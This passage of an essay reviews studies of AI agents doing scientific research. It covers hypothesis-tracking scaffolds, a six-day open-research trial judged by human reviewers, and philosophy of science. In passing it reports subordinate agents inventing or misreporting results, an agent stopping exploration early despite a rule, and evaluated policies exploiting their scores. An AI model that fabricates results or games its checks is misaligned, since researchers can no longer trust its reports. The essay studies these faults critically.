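This comparison doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The two scaffolds differed mainly in format. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and commands as a single text, while in the other it issues commands through a structured interface. Neither made the agent test its hypotheses or reconsider them. Sgouritsa and colleagues used a very different kind of scaffold when they doubled PaLM 2's score on causal problems by asking it eight questions.

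Even a change of format sometimes made a large difference. GPT-OSS-120B never succeeded at the catalyst task in ReAct and always succeeded with the structured interface. On a task to train a model to predict the properties of materials, its success rate rose from 0 per cent in ReAct to 80 per cent with the structured interface. But Claude was better at identifying molecules from spectra in ReAct, where it succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent with the structured interface. The statistical model used a single effect for each scaffold across all language models, so effects in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

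It is also hard to say what "reasoning ability" refers to with only three models. Any other measure that ranks them in the same order, such as the amount of computation used in training, would have predicted success about as well.

### Starting from a successful run

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether examples of good work would help. They replayed steps from an earlier run of the same task, which had either succeeded or failed, and had the agent continue as if the steps were its own. They replayed either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two.

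Seeing one or two successful steps improved the agents' results when they predicted the properties of materials. On the ion, molecular structure and chemical synthesis planning tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run. Nearly complete failed runs sharply reduced success on the ion and structure tasks, to 12 per cent or less.

This shows how much a run depends on what is already in the transcript, but it is weak evidence about whether agents can learn a method from examples. The first step of a successful ion run might be to list the available reagents, which most agents would do anyway. By the last step, the transcript contains all the experiments and probably the conclusion, so the agent only has to write down the answer. A better test would show the agent a complete solution for one mixture and then give it a different mixture to solve.

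Ríos-García and colleagues argue that developers will have to make reasoning itself a training target. The experiment doesn't test this proposal, because the inserted steps are only text the model reads and don't change its parameters. The closest evidence comes from much smaller problems. In Jhaveri and colleagues' study, student models learned to refute their own guesses by copying a teacher that did this, and they continued without being prompted. It is an open question whether the same training would work for a 40-step inquiry.

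### Writing the norm into the scaffold

Developers can build a scaffold that requires a model to keep track of its hypotheses, instead of training it to do so. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes one such scaffold, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent has to enter each hypothesis in a register, with a probability and its reasons for it. It can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below, and it can shelve a hypothesis that it can't test further. The register keeps every entry, so a person can later see which evidence led the agent to change a probability.

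In one case, the agent gave a hypothesis a probability of 0.35, attached evidence against it, lowered the probability to 0.16 and declared it refuted. By Bayes' rule, this change is right if the evidence was about 2.8 times as likely under the alternatives as under the hypothesis:

$$\frac{0.35/0.65}{0.16/0.84} \approx 2.8.$$

The protocol doesn't ask the agent for this ratio, or check it. The agent simply states its new probability and explains it.

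The research questions came from materials science. A network that predicts the forces between atoms favours one crystal structure for some compounds and a different one for others. The agent had to find out which compounds went with which structure and explain why. In one run, an agent using GPT-5.5 proposed 16 hypotheses, resolved or shelved all of them, and merged those that held up into a rule to which it gave a probability of 0.97. In another, it gave a plausible textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 based on the evidence.

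Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with one that used the same model and computational tools but made and revised plans instead of keeping a register. They ran each agent three times. The planning agent spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The zero is partly a product of the method, since every suitable register entry counted as a belief update and the planning agent had no register, so it may have updated its beliefs without stating that it had.

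The comparison doesn't cover the more important question of whether the agent with the register reached better conclusions. The agent did test its final rules on compounds it had not yet examined, but it also judged whether its own evidence was sound. Every hypothesis it gave an initial probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that this could mean either that its confidence was well founded or that it didn't test its favourite ideas hard enough. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support.

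The protocol also depends on whether the model uses it. With GPT-5.5, agents proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and left none open. With GPT-5.4-mini, they proposed an average of 6.7 and left about a third open. In one of three runs with the older GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran its calculations but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses. A scaffold can make a norm easier to follow and violations easier to see, but it can't guarantee that an agent tests its ideas well.

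### Six days on an open question

Unlike the ion exercise, research usually has no known answer, and newer models have shown different strengths and weaknesses on open questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for the model's running costs and additional computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper, which an author of the original paper reviewed.

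Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data.

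One question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left before its original deadline, it settled on a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the step from a few failed attempts to this conclusion "a huge leap".

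Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that each of six approaches has a 20 per cent chance of working, and that a small test detects a working approach only 30 per cent of the time and wrongly approves a useless one 5 per cent of the time. After a failed test, the chance that the approach works is still

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.16.$$

If the six approaches are independent, the chance that at least one works has fallen only from 74 to 64 per cent. The agent would have learned very little, and it would have done better to run a larger test of the most promising approach than to write a paper about the failures.

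This fault is nearly the opposite of the one Ríos-García and colleagues emphasised. These agents did give up hypotheses when the evidence went against them. One overturned its own main claim by running a fair comparison with a rival method. The other noticed a result that seemed to reverse its conclusion, checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the logs. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. The agents treated a failed test as evidence against a hypothesis, but they didn't ask whether the test could have succeeded.

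The agents also made poor use of criticism. The scaffold included an automatic reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such a reviewer to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. They add that both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

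Rules in the scaffold didn't prevent these faults. In trial runs, agents settled on an idea too early, so Kirgis and colleagues told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subordinate agent decided that they had explored enough. One agent stopped exploring after five hours. As in Takahara and Mizoguchi's protocol, where an agent certified its own evidence, the rule let an AI decide whether an AI had complied.

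The agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think this may be a side effect of learning from human text. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it seems to judge what is feasible by how long the work would take a person. In a further run on the detector question, GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own scaffold, had most of the same faults but spent its $3,000 in just over two days, so the explanation doesn't fit every model.

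Two papers are a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the company had restricted the model's abilities in AI research. The agents had no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them toward negative papers. The reviewers had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the scores were low enough that a modest bias wouldn't change the verdict on these papers.

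### When the process matters

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude from their results that the way these agents reach their findings cannot justify those findings. Knowledge requires more than a true belief, and an agent that ignores contrary evidence may be right only by luck.

A traditional reply is that it doesn't matter where a hypothesis comes from. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which a scientist may get an idea from a dream, from the context of justification, in which others examine the case for it. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes how Mario Krenn, a physicist, and two colleagues used an AI system to design gravitational-wave detectors. The system found more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than those of human experts. After half a year of analysis, the physicists still didn't understand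 the general idea behind the designs, but they could calculate how well each one would work, using software that had no part in finding it. The case for the designs rests on that calculation, so it would be just as strong if the system had found them by guessing.

The reply works only when someone can check the result separately. The agent's own search was the only support for the claim that no detector of unfamiliar data is possible, because the claim doesn't come with a design to test. If the search was careless, there is little reason to believe the claim. The same is true of many scientific claims, such as that a drug has no serious side effects or that nothing else explains a correlation. Readers of such claims have to trust that the researchers looked properly, so an agent's process matters as much as its answer.

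### Aims for a machine scientist

Krenn and the philosopher Champion propose an approach that does not rely on copying human scientists. Philosophers and scientists would work out the aims of science, including understanding, curiosity, surprise and novelty, and define them so that computers can pursue them and the definitions apply to both people and machines.

Their best example is understanding. The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without calculating exactly. Krenn's group used this idea to write Theseus, a program that designs experiments in quantum optics. Theseus represents each experiment as a graph and removes every part the experiment doesn't need. In one case, the physicists saw at once why a solution worked and extended it to a more complicated kind of experiment. But it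 was the physicists who understood the solution, and it is less clear how to apply de Regt's standard to a computer, for which exact calculation is easy. Krenn and his colleagues suggest testing instead whether a machine can teach what it knows to a person, though they concede that nobody could run such a test on a large scale.

Surprise already has a mathematical definition. The Bayesian surprise of some evidence $e$ is the amount by which it changes one's beliefs about the hypotheses $h_i$:

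$$S = \sum_i P(h_i \mid e) \ln \frac{P(h_i \mid e)}{P(h_i)}.$$

When the travel agent's customer chose the shortest flight, the probability that she wanted short flights rose from 0.4 to about 0.842, and the surprise was

$$0.842 \ln \frac{0.842}{0.4} + 0.158 \ln \frac{0.158}{0.6} \approx 0.42.$$

Like expected information gain, this measure gives no credit for noise. But an agent that reports its own beliefs, as in Takahara and Mizoguchi's register, can still produce as much surprise as it likes by overreacting to everything. So the measure is useful only for an agent that already updates its beliefs properly.

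Other aims have been hard to define. Krenn's group had the heads of research groups rate how interesting they found research ideas written by an AI. The group collected more than 4,000 ratings, but Krenn and Champion say they still can't explain what makes an idea interesting.

They also suggest automating part of the philosophy of science. Programmers would write rules for forming hypotheses and designing experiments as policies for artificial agents. The agents would follow these policies in simulated worlds, and a program would keep the ones that led to the best discoveries. This method would judge norms by their results, without a teacher to imitate. It is similar to Kuhn's account of how scientists acquired their methods, except that the successes and failures would occur in a simulation.

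The main risk is that the policies would fit the simulated worlds too closely. If no world contained a hidden cause like smoking in the lighter example, a policy that never looked for one would save time and win. Krenn and Champion warn that policies may exploit whatever score the programmers choose, and they would consider keeping a varied set of policies instead of only the winner. Kuhn's point about spreading risks is a reason to keep several, even if one policy scores best in every simulation.
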